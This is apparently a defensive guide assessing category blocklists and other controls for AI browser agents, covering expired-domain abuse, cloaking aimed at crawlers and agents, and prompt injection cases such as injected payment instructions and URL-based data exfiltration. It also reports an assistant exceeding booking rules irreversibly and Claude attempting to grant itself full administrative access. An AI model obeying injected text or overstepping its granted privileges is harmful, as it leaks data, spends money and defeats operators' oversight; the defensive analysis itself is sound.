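An older study, *Domain-Z* (2016), directly counted domains that expired and were then re-registered for malicious use. Over six years, it identified 27,758 such domains from public blocklists and 238,279 that malware had looked up.

Some expired domains still receive visitors because other websites and programs refer to them. In 2019, So and colleagues paid $1,464.64, about $7 each, for 201 expired domains that had once had heavy traffic. The domains received 650 million requests in four months, although a few of them accounted for much of the traffic. In a more recent case described by Infoblox, major news sites kept requesting content from a marketing company's expired domain. The requests failed for years, until an attacker bought the domain in February 2026 and began sending the news sites' visitors to malware. A correct "news"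 label on those sites would not have protected an agent.

If the registry deletes a domain before a new owner buys it, the new registration has a new creation date, and an age rule based on that date will refuse the domain for 30 days. A domain that changes hands before deletion typically keeps its old date and passes. A rule based on when the supplier first saw the domain may miss both kinds of domain.

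ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* warns that web filters may rate these domains as low risk because of their history. The best defence is for the filter to treat a domain as unlabelled if its creation date is later than the date of its label, because the label then describes a previous owner's site. The operator should ask whether the supplier does this. Where the registry doesn't publish creation dates, the supplier can look for signs of a new owner in DNS records, as *Domain-Z* proposed, though an ordinary change of hosting company can look similar.

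Operators should also be cautious about permitting "parked" domains, which have an owner but no real site. Many are expired names, and Krebs on Security reported in December 2025 that most parked domains now serve malicious content.

### Requests to change a label

Categorization services accept correction requests from site owners and visitors. An owner can use the same process to seek a harmless label that the site doesn't deserve. If the reviewer accepts the owner's description without checking it, or looks only once at a page that the owner changes the next day, the service will replace a correct label with a wrong one. A service that relies on volunteers' votes, as OpenDNS did, also has to prevent one person from voting through several accounts.

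The process can also fail in the other direction if somebody requests a forbidden label for a rival's site. The operator would experience this as overblocking.

How often a site operator's request for a harmless label succeeds depends on how the supplier reviews it. The 2020 audit doesn't show the success rate, because its counts include all label changes, whatever the reason. An agent's operator can ask the supplier what share of requests it grants, whether a person opens the site before the label is changed, and whether anyone checks the site again some weeks later. A supplier that can't answer probably has a weak review process.

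When a site moves from a forbidden category to a permitted one, the filter can also keep blocking it until the operator's own reviewer has checked it. This should not create much work. McAfee changed 15 of 1,000 existing labels between the audit's two checks. Even if every change had moved a site out of a forbidden category, an agent that uses 5,000 domains would have produced 75 sites to review at that rate, and the real number would be much smaller. To detect these moves, the filter needs a record of earlier labels, which the operator can build from its own logs if the supplier doesn't offer one.

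### Pages that differ for crawlers and agents

Cloaking means showing different pages to different visitors at the same URL. A site can recognize a labelling crawler by its IP address or the browser name it sends, then show it a harmless page. The labelling service bases its label on that page, but an agent visiting the same URL gets a different one.

Most of the measurements come from phishing kits, ready-made packages of code for building phishing sites. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Of these kits, 46.1% refused visitors from listed network addresses, including those of search engines, security companies and universities, 24% checked the visitor's internet provider, and 21.8% had no evasion mechanism.

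*PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites two other studies with different rates. One found cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits. The other found that the share of phishing sites that cloaked their pages with code in the visitor's browser rose from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. The second study's rates are lower partly because it covers only one kind of cloaking. The first also counted kits rather than sites, and one kit can produce hundreds of sites. Cloaking seems to be common on phishing sites, but these studies don't cover gambling or piracy sites, whose owners may have less reason to hide from a crawler.

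Which rule can catch a site depends on what the site shows the crawler. One kit that Ousat and colleagues reproduce returns a "not found" error to unwanted visitors. A crawler that gets only an error has nothing to label, so a default that refuses unlabelled sites would still stop the agent. A decoy page is more dangerous because it can get the site a permitted label. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes buyers of expired domains who show decoys to scanners. One of these buyers has operated since at least 2020.

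Crawlers that look more like the intended victims find more phishing. Nakano and colleagues, at the Japanese telecoms group NTT and its security company, built a system that chooses a browser profile and network location for each suspicious address. In a 21-day test on 32,487 addresses, it raised the detection rate by up to 33.8% compared with a standard crawler running in a US data centre. That figure is the best of several combinations and comes from a security vendor, but it supports the idea that labels from a single, recognizable crawler will miss some sites.

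A site can also single out AI agents. *A Whole New World* (2025) argues that agents are easier to recognize than people because many of them use the same automation software and behave alike. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested this on a website built for the study. Seven agents, including Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Agent, booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the students and from each other, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven. A site can observe a visitor's behavior only after sending the first page, so it can't use that behavior to choose the first page, but it can change the page afterwards.

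The ability to recognize agents doesn't show that many sites use it against them. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to an ordinary Chrome browser with what they sent to the same software under other names:

| Name announced | Sites that refused it | Sites that sent altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
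| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Sites that treated AI agents differently usually refused them. Most of the altered pages were shorter or simpler versions that the unknown bot also received. Only four sites sent agents text that was addressed to AI systems and missing from the browser's version. On three of them, the text was documentation or an introduction to it. The fourth, a major news publisher, added text sponsored by a bank to the pages it sent to agents, but not to those it sent to browsers and Googlebot.

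This is mildly reassuring about the scans for injected instructions described earlier, which would have missed text that only agents receive. Of 77 sites with wording typical of injected instructions, 76 also showed it to ordinary browsers. But Chen and colleagues searched mainly popular sites, which would not include an attacker's disposable domain. Their test also relied on changing the announced name, whereas an agent in the user's own browser usually announces itself as that browser.

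Sites that refuse other bots may also refuse a categorization service's crawler if it announces its name. The service would then have to label those sites without seeing their content.

The main defence is to classify the copy of the page that the agent receives. A classifier can do this in the browser or on a proxy that decrypts the traffic, but not if it fetches its own copy from a data centre, even at the moment of the visit.

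### Harmful pages on shared platforms

A page on a free website builder usually inherits the platform's label, as the 2020 audit found for blogs, so an attacker who opens an account there gets a harmless label immediately. Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh (2022) measured phishing on such sites in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains*. They collected 4.5 million links to sites built under another company's domain, posted on Twitter and Facebook between January 2020 and August 2022. Security products flagged 34,700 of the links (about 0.8%) as phishing, and 25,200 of those led to 17 free website builders. Two reviewers checked 5,000 of the flagged pages on these builders and confirmed that 93% were phishing.

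Refusing every link of this kind would therefore have blocked about 129 other links for each phishing link. The true ratio was probably lower, because the security products will have missed some phishing pages and the two social networks had already removed some phishing links.

A rule based on domain age is almost useless here, because the confirmed phishing pages sat on domains with a median age of 13.7 years, compared with 71 days for phishing sites on their own domains. The pages were also hard to find. Google had indexed only 4.1% of the phishing pages on the 17 builders, and a new page on such a platform doesn't need a new security certificate, so it doesn't appear in the certificate logs that many security companies watch.

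The data are several years old, but the problem persists. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) report for Interisle that phishing on free hosting accounts fell in their 2025 study, mostly because of a drop on Google's Blogspot, and rose again in 2026 as attackers moved to other platforms. They warn that companies tend to trust every address under developer platform domains such as pages.dev and windows.net. Infoblox tracked one group of scammers who created nearly 10,000 short-lived hosting accounts a month on Microsoft's Azure until they went quiet in July 2026.

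Blocking the companies that host these sites would make too much of the web unreachable. Cloudflare's network hosted 587,784 of the 1.36 million attackers' domains in Mashood and Nabeel's 2026 collection, but it also hosts a large share of legitimate sites.

Software repositories have a related weakness. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, names its publishers after internet domains. Researchers at the University of Southern California and the University of Twente found that 15.2% of these names belonged to domains that had expired or changed hands, according to Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years*. For 214 of the names, new packages kept appearing after someone else registered the domain. The original publishers may well have released them, so the figure measures opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. A programming agent would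 download all these packages from the same permitted hostname.

The best rule for sites hosted on website builders is to treat each account's hostname as a separate site and ignore the label it inherits from the platform. An account without its own label is then treated like any other unlabelled site. This works for addresses such as shopname.builder.example, but not for builder.example/shopname, where the filter has to read the path. If the agent needs only a few accounts on a platform, its operator can block the platform and allow those accounts by name.

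### How quickly blocklists react

Categories such as phishing and malware depend on somebody finding the page after the attack has begun. Saha Roy and colleagues followed more than 31,400 phishing pages on the 17 website builders between November 2022 and March 2023. They checked four phishing blocklists, including Google Safe Browsing, and 76 other security tools. The blocklists and browser protection tools covered a much smaller share of these pages than of phishing sites that had their own domains, and took longer to detect the pages on website builders.

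Published reaction times are hard to compare because they start from different events. The median in Lim and colleagues' study, for example, starts when the domain is registered, so it includes any time the attacker waited before using it. Saha Roy and colleagues write that phishing sites usually disappear within a few hours of launch, but the domains in Lim's study stayed reachable for much longer. An agent's operator needs to know the time from the first malicious use of a page until the installed block first refuses it.

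Suppose a phishing page attracts visits at a steady rate for T hours, and a blocklist that eventually lists a share k of such pages does so after t hours. If t is less than T, the share of visits that the list prevents is

k × (1 − t/T).

In an invented example, a blocklist that covers 80% of ordinary phishing sites and blocks them 12 hours into a 48-hour attack prevents 60% of visits. If the same list covers 50% of phishing pages on shared platforms and blocks them after 36 hours, it prevents 12.5% of visits to those pages. Both shares are lower for an agent that opens links as soon as an email arrives, because most of its visits come before the sites are listed.

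The results of a phishing test on an ordinary browser may not apply to an agent that uses the same browser engine, because the agent's maker may have turned off or replaced the browser's warnings. The tester should use the agent product itself, in an isolated environment with invented logins, and have it visit live phishing pages repeatedly over the first two days. As in the test for prompt injection, the tester should count the blocklist's refusals separately from the model's. *MalURLBench* (2026), an academic benchmark, evaluates how vulnerable agents are to malicious web addresses. A good score on a test of the model's judgement would be little evidence that the blocklist works.

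Security vendors also test phishing protection, often including their own products. Their results are useful only if the vendors disclose where the pages came from, how old each page was when it was visited, and whether competing products received the same pages at the same time.

### What evasion costs an attacker

Many attackers make little effort to hide. Ousat and colleagues found that 21.8% of phishing kits used no evasion and that 126 kits blocked visitors from virtually identical lists of addresses. A crawler that connects from an address outside those lists may get the real phishing page. The researchers also found few important changes in method over the years. They concluded that most of the kits were predictable enough to make detection easier, but acknowledged that their collection may have missed more sophisticated ones.

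A category block therefore stops many low-effort attempts. An attacker who sends the same link to thousands of people has little reason to replace it just because one company's filter blocks it. A more careful attacker must also spend time finding a usable domain, maintaining decoys and replacing sites as the service corrects its labels.

Trying to get past a filter can cost very little. At the roughly $7 that So and colleagues paid per domain, 20 attempts would cost about $146, and an account on a free website builder costs nothing. These sums might discourage somebody who sends out thousands of links in the hope that a few will work, but they would not discourage somebody who wants one company's customer records. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports a much higher figure, an Infoblox estimate that one group spent over $7 million on more than 10,000 expired domains, or around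 $700 each. That group wanted the domains' visitors and search rankings, so its spending doesn't show what it costs to get past a filter.

### Checklist for testing

The operator should run these tests in addition to the sampling test on ordinary forbidden sites:

1. **Recheck ownership changes.** Every month, compare the creation date of each domain on the exception list with the date of its approval. Do the same every quarter for the other domains that the agent visits most, using the dates of their labels. If the domain is newer than the approval or label, treat it as unlabelled. Include the company's own domains, and remove a domain from every rule before letting it expire.
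2. **Fetch pages as the agent would.** Take a few hundred permitted pages from the agent's log and open each one through the agent's own browser and network. Open it twice in an ordinary browser at about the same time. Pages change between visits anyway, and Chen and colleagues found that a simple comparison would flag 7.2% of sites by chance. Count only differences larger than those between the two ordinary visits, and have a person check whether the label fits the agent's copy.
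3. **Sample shared platforms separately.** Collect at least 100 forbidden or malicious pages from website builders, developer platforms and file-sharing sites, and report their miss rate as a separate group, alongside the popularity and language groups in the sampling test.

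## Calculate the remaining risk and compare other controls

Once the operator has a catch rate, a count of interrupted tasks and a list of ways around the block, the next step is to estimate how much harm still gets through. Accidents and attacks need separate calculations. The inputs in the worked examples are illustrative, and an operator should replace them with measurements.

### Accidental visits

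The expected number of forbidden pages that an agent loads by accident is

N × p × (1 − r),

where N is the number of page loads, p is the share that would go to forbidden sites without a block, and r is the catch rate. Suppose an agent loads 10,000 pages a month, 0.5% of them are forbidden, and the block catches 95% of those. Of the 50 forbidden attempts, 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 2.5 get through on average.

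If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one forbidden load in a month would be 1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. An operator who had promised that no agent would ever open pornography would therefore break that promise in most months.

Misses aren't independent, because a wrong label lets a site through every time, for every agent that relies on the same labels. Agents with similar tasks also get similar search results, so they tend to find the same missed site. The effect depends on how the 50 attempts are spread:

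| How the 50 attempts fall | Chance that at least one gets through | Average number that get through when any do |
|---|---|---|
| One at each of 50 sites | 92% | 2.7 |
| Five at each of 10 sites | 40% | 6.2 |
| Ten at each of five sites | 23% | 11 |
| All 50 at one site | 5% | 50 |

The average is 2.5 in every row. With clustering, more months have no missed loads and the remaining months have more of them, but a reviewer can more easily stop them early. If a reviewer notices the missed site after its third load and blocks it by name, this prevents the other 47 loads in the last row.

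The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs. A test that missed 15 of 300 forbidden sites gives a miss rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of 3.1% to 8.1%, so the expected number of loads could range from 1.5 to 4.0. The catch rate should also reflect the kinds of site this agent encounters, as in the earlier weighted example.

Retries can increase the number of forbidden loads. If the operator measured p in report-only mode, it doesn't include retries, because the agent was never refused a page and so never looked for a replacement. If q is the chance that a replacement is also forbidden, and the agent keeps trying until a page opens, each original attempt to open a forbidden page leads to (1 − r) ÷ (1 − rq) forbidden loads on average. For an agent searching for a film, q might be 50%, which would raise the expected number of forbidden loads from 2.5 to about 4.8.

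### The share of a harm that the block can prevent

For explicit material, loading the page is the harm. For most other rows in the table of harms, the operator has to count losses instead of page loads. If a share s of a harm occurs on sites in blocked categories, the block prevents at most s × r of that harm.

If 30% of unapproved spending would happen on gambling and trading sites, and the block catches 95% of that spending, it removes at most 28.5% of the total and leaves at least 71.5%. Perfect labels would remove only another 1.5 percentage points, while a control that stopped a tenth of the spending on permitted sites would remove another 7.

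The true reduction may be smaller than s × r because an agent blocked from one site can cause the same loss on a permitted one, and because other controls might have prevented some of the losses anyway.

The value of s varies widely between harms. It might be 90% for explicit material, where the block removes up to 85.5%, and 5% for leaks of customer data, where the block removes less than 5%. Sometimes s is zero. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, describes a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The assistant did all of this in the booking system that the user had asked it to use.

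### Attacks

Neither formula works against a determined attacker, who needs only one site that the block misses and can look for it in advance. When estimating losses from such an attack, the operator should therefore ignore the average catch rate and set r to zero.

More useful inputs are how often injected text reaches the agent, how often the agent obeys it, and how much money each successful attack can take. Suppose an agent reads 2,000 pages a year with injected payment instructions and obeys 0.1% of them. That makes two successful attacks a year. If the agent can pay only with a card holding £50, and nobody refills the card without checking, the two attacks together can take at most £50. If the agent can use the company's main account, one attack could empty it. A better model would reduce the number of successful attacks but would not cap the loss, as the card does.

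OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends limiting the harm an attack can do if it succeeds. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer's software caps the refunds each customer can get. OpenAI also doubts that filters can recognize the best attacks, because these resemble ordinary business emails. One such email, from 2025, succeeded in 50% of tests.

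An attacker needs two things, which OpenAI calls a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. A category blocklist removes a few of each. A risk limit has to block the sink or cap what can pass through it, even if the attacker controls the agent's next decision.

### Official advice on refusing by default

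The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that gateways, the points where an organization's network meets other networks, allow only approved domains. It argues that this removes one of the most common routes for stealing data. It considers even a loose list of approved domains, such as every domain ending in .au or the 1,000 most popular websites, safer than relying only on a list of malicious domains.

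The formal rule in those guidelines accepts an approved list of website categories in place of a list of domains. This is the reverse of a category blocklist. An operator might permit news, government and reference sites and refuse everything else, including sites with no label, as new sites often are. This is much stricter than a blocklist towards unlabelled sites, but a site wrongly labelled with a permitted category still gets through. The agency also advises blocking domains that people can register anonymously for free, and attempts to reach a website by its IP address.

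Advice written for agents is less specific about websites. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies include deny lists among the hard constraints an operator should set, but warn against relying on any single mechanism. They want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. They recommend an approved list for an agent's tools, though not for websites.

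The guidance therefore supports using a category blocklist as one layer of protection, but not relying on it to limit how much can be lost.

### Allowlists

An allowlist restricts an agent to approved sites even if an attacker controls the agent, provided that the filter checks the site actually reached. However, the list needs upkeep and blocks some legitimate work. These drawbacks are small for an agent that uses four sites but too great for one that researches unfamiliar subjects.

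The agent remains exposed to whatever the allowlisted sites host. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateway security guidance package* gives an example in which a company's proxies block new domains and known malicious sites. An employee still downloads a harmful document from a trusted partner's web portal, because the company had put the portal on its allowlist and therefore did not scan its files. An operator should scan files for malware even when they come from an allowlisted site.

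### Permission for each site

A permission prompt lets the user apply knowledge that no category label contains, such as the fact that the company changed banks last week, but it protects the user only if they read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust and attributes some of it to habit, fatigue and pressure to keep working. Several participants also described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more there than expected. The same can happen on an approved website, as the gym booking shows.

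Some users stop answering approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports involved both. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often prompts prevent harm.

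### Confirmation of consequential actions

Asking the user to approve a payment or message puts a check just before the loss would happen, whatever the site's category. It also interrupts the user less often than asking about every site. However, the evidence suggests that people don't respond to such prompts well.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews each action automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

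Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not protecting their own files. But Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those requests are probably harmless. The classifier itself missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment and, after improvements, 7% of the attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research.

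These results matter for Anthropic's decision to ask before opening financial sites instead of blocking them. In the spending example, the block removed up to 28.5% of the harm. If a person refused only 13.6% of the dangerous requests the block used to stop, asking would remove at most 3.9%. People might do much better with financial sites, because a bank's name is easier to judge than a programming command, but an operator shouldn't assume that asking is nearly as effective as blocking.

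Better prompts help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. In its example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right.

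Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The table shows the results for three of them:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
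| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from about 20 points better to four points worse. Volunteers who face an unsafe request half the time are probably more alert than an employee who sees one a year. They still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests under the best conditions, so confirmation reduces risk but can't enforce the limit by itself.

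The six agencies advise that the operator, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples include deleting critical records and sending data out of the network.

### Chrome's task-specific sets of sites

Google's design for the agent in Chrome gives each task its own list of sites. As Parker describes it, a gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. An origin is roughly a site, defined by its hostname, protocol and port. The agent may only read some origins, but may read and act on others. For a recipe task, it might read a cooking site and fill a basket at one supermarket, but it would have no access to the user's email.

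In the full design, the browser hides frames that come from unrelated origins, so an injected advertisement may never reach the model. Data from the readable sites can go only to sites where the agent may act. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't send it instructions directly.

The list adapts to the task without an administrator, which is a major advantage over an ordinary allowlist. But a model helps decide what is relevant, and it can keep the agent from finishing by excluding too much or let it reach accounts it doesn't need by including too much. Google first shipped a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may both read and act.

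An independent test suggests that this separation was still weak in several products in early 2026. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, examined seven browsers with built-in or added agents. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another, but an agent may be able to read both. The researchers used a page containing a prompt injection to steal another site's content through ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, but the researchers did not complete it on them. In such products, the separation between sites depends on the model's ability to resist injection.

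Separating sites also can't stop an attack that stays within one site. Villa and Tan's system restricts individual parts of a page. An agent sent to buy a bow tie can use the checkout but not the password settings, and it sees reviews only if the task needs them. In their main tests, attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. The system works without changes to websites, but it doesn't stop a fake review from persuading the agent to buy the wrong bow tie, because reading reviews and buying are both part of the task.

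### OpenAI's check for public addresses

A web address can carry data as well as name a page. If an injected instruction makes an agent open attacker.example/collect?data= followed by a customer's email address, the attacker can read the email address in the site's log. The agent may do this while loading an image, without the user noticing.

OpenAI checks whether its independent crawler has already recorded the exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If there is no match, the agent has to try another site or show the user a warning. Chrome also limits addresses written by the model to known public ones.

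OpenAI's check and a category blocklist cover different risks. A well-known pirate site passes OpenAI's check because it is public, but it fails the category rule. The attacker's new collection address may have no forbidden label, but it fails OpenAI's check because nobody has published it. Legitimate links that are private or newly created, such as a link to one customer's order, also fail OpenAI's check.

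OpenAI promises only that the check prevents data from leaking unnoticed through the web address itself. The check doesn't ensure that a page's content is safe or stop the agent from following instructions on the page. The security blog Embrace The Red calls the change a significant improvement but notes that small leaks remain possible, since an attacker can learn something from which public pages an agent opens. The check also has to cover every feature that can open a link, and the earlier version was missing from some of OpenAI's apps.

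### Information-flow control

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it may go. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to browser agents. Each part of a page has two labels, one for whether the content is trustworthy and one for who may read it. On a shop's page, the price is trusted and public, a customer review is untrusted, and only the user and the shop may read the last digits of a saved card.

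The agent at first sees a placeholder instead of the review. A second model, which has no tools, can process the hidden text and store its answer behind another placeholder. If the agent asks to see the review itself, the software treats everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by a stranger. It then requires a person's approval for clicks and form submissions on trusted sites, where the user may be logged in. It also requires approval before private data goes to a site that isn't allowed to read it.

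The new system was tested on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, under the worst-case assumption that an attacker could dictate the model's output whenever untrusted text reached it. No attack succeeded. A rival defence that asks for approval only when data crosses between sites let through 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks, partly because it did not cover attacks within a single site. With the new system, agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

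This control gives the strongest guarantee of those compared here. But an operator can't simply switch it on for the open web, because the user has to list trusted sites and the owners of those sites have to label their content. The system also needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed an ideal person who always recognizes an unsafe request. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were much less reliable than that.

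### Withholding credentials

Anthropic recommends using Claude in Chrome in a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. An agent that can't get into an account can't empty it, whichever page the injected text appears on, and this limit doesn't depend on judging pages correctly.

Hiding a password from the model is a weaker control. The password manager 1Password can fill in a login without the password reaching Claude. An attacker then can't steal the password through the agent, but the agent is still logged in and can act. To limit what the agent can do, the operator has to restrict the account, as with the view-only bank login suggested earlier.

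The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent the fewest privileges its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job ends, and never letting it change its own privileges. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A classifier blocked the attempt, but an agent without permission to assign roles would have failed even if nothing had blocked it.

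### How the controls compare

The table assumes the operator has installed each control correctly. The second column shows what protection remains when an attacker controls the agent's next action.

| Control | What it still guarantees | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category blocklist | No visits to sites with a forbidden label | Refuses some sites that tasks need | Missed, new or disguised sites |
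| Allowlist | No connection to unlisted sites | Upkeep, and work on other sites | Harmful content or a new owner on a listed site |
| Permission for each site | A person decides before the first visit | Frequent interruptions | Habitual approval; harm on an approved site |
| Confirmation of actions | A person decides before the loss, if the software recognizes the action | Fewer interruptions, but at critical moments | Habitual approval; prompts that omit the consequence |
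| Chrome's sets of sites (full design) | Data stays among the sites chosen for the task | Some useful sites refused | A wrong choice of sites; attacks within one site |
| OpenAI's address check | No automatic visits to addresses that aren't already public | Warnings for private and new links | Small leaks; data sent by form or message |
| Information-flow control | No consequential action based on untrusted text without approval | Labels from site owners, and approvals | Wrong labels; careless approval |
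| Withheld credentials | No use of accounts outside the agent's reach | Tasks that need those accounts | Privileges that are too broad; sessions left open |

### Three deployments

A research agent on the open web can't use a short allowlist, but the operator can limit the possible damage by running it in an isolated environment with no logins, company files or means of payment. An injected instruction can still distort the agent's report or reveal the research question, so someone should check important findings at their source. The category block helps here by reducing accidental visits, and the operator can count the measured reduction when calculating the remaining risk.

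The bookkeeping agent needs only four sites, such as a bank, an accounting package, a payroll service and a tax office. An allowlist already blocks everything else, so a category blocklist adds almost nothing. The remaining danger is on the four allowed sites, because suppliers' invoices contain text written by outsiders. A view-only bank login stops the agent from making payments. A person should use a separate login to release payments and approve changes to suppliers' bank details. The payroll and tax accounts need the same restrictions. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, supports this kind of design. It argues for specialized agents with limits written in code instead of general agents that rely on a model's judgement.

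The browser assistant with the user's logins is the hardest case, because it combines untrusted pages, private data and the power to act. Blocking adult and piracy sites removes little of that risk. The operator should first move the assistant to a separate browser profile with fewer logins. For the accounts it still needs, the account itself has to enforce the limit, such as a low payment cap or a confirmation on a separate device that shows the amount and the recipient. If an account offers no such restriction and the possible loss is unacceptable, the assistant shouldn't have access to it.

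All three deployments need a log that the agent can't edit. The Australian Signals Directorate's gateway guidelines call for recording the web address, time, user, amount of data sent and received, and network addresses. For a category block, the operator should also record the label returned, the rule that matched and the final site after any redirect.

| Deployment | What the block may be credited with | What carries the limit | What else to log | What to retest |
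|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent on the open web | The measured reduction in accidental visits | Isolation, with no logins, private files or means of payment | A sample of permitted pages, with a reviewer's verdict on each | Catch rate twice a year; every route to the web after each update |
| Bookkeeping agent on four sites | Almost nothing beyond the allowlist | The allowlist and restricted accounts, with payments released by a person | Refused sites, uploads, and changes to suppliers' bank details | Whether the view-only login can make a test payment; redirects; who owns each listed domain |
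| Browser assistant with the user's logins | Fewer visits to known adult and piracy sites; no credit against injection | Fewer logins, and caps enforced by the accounts that remain | Sites approved, actions confirmed or refused, and messages sent | Injection tests after each model or browser update; whether users refuse a planted unsafe request; which accounts are logged in |
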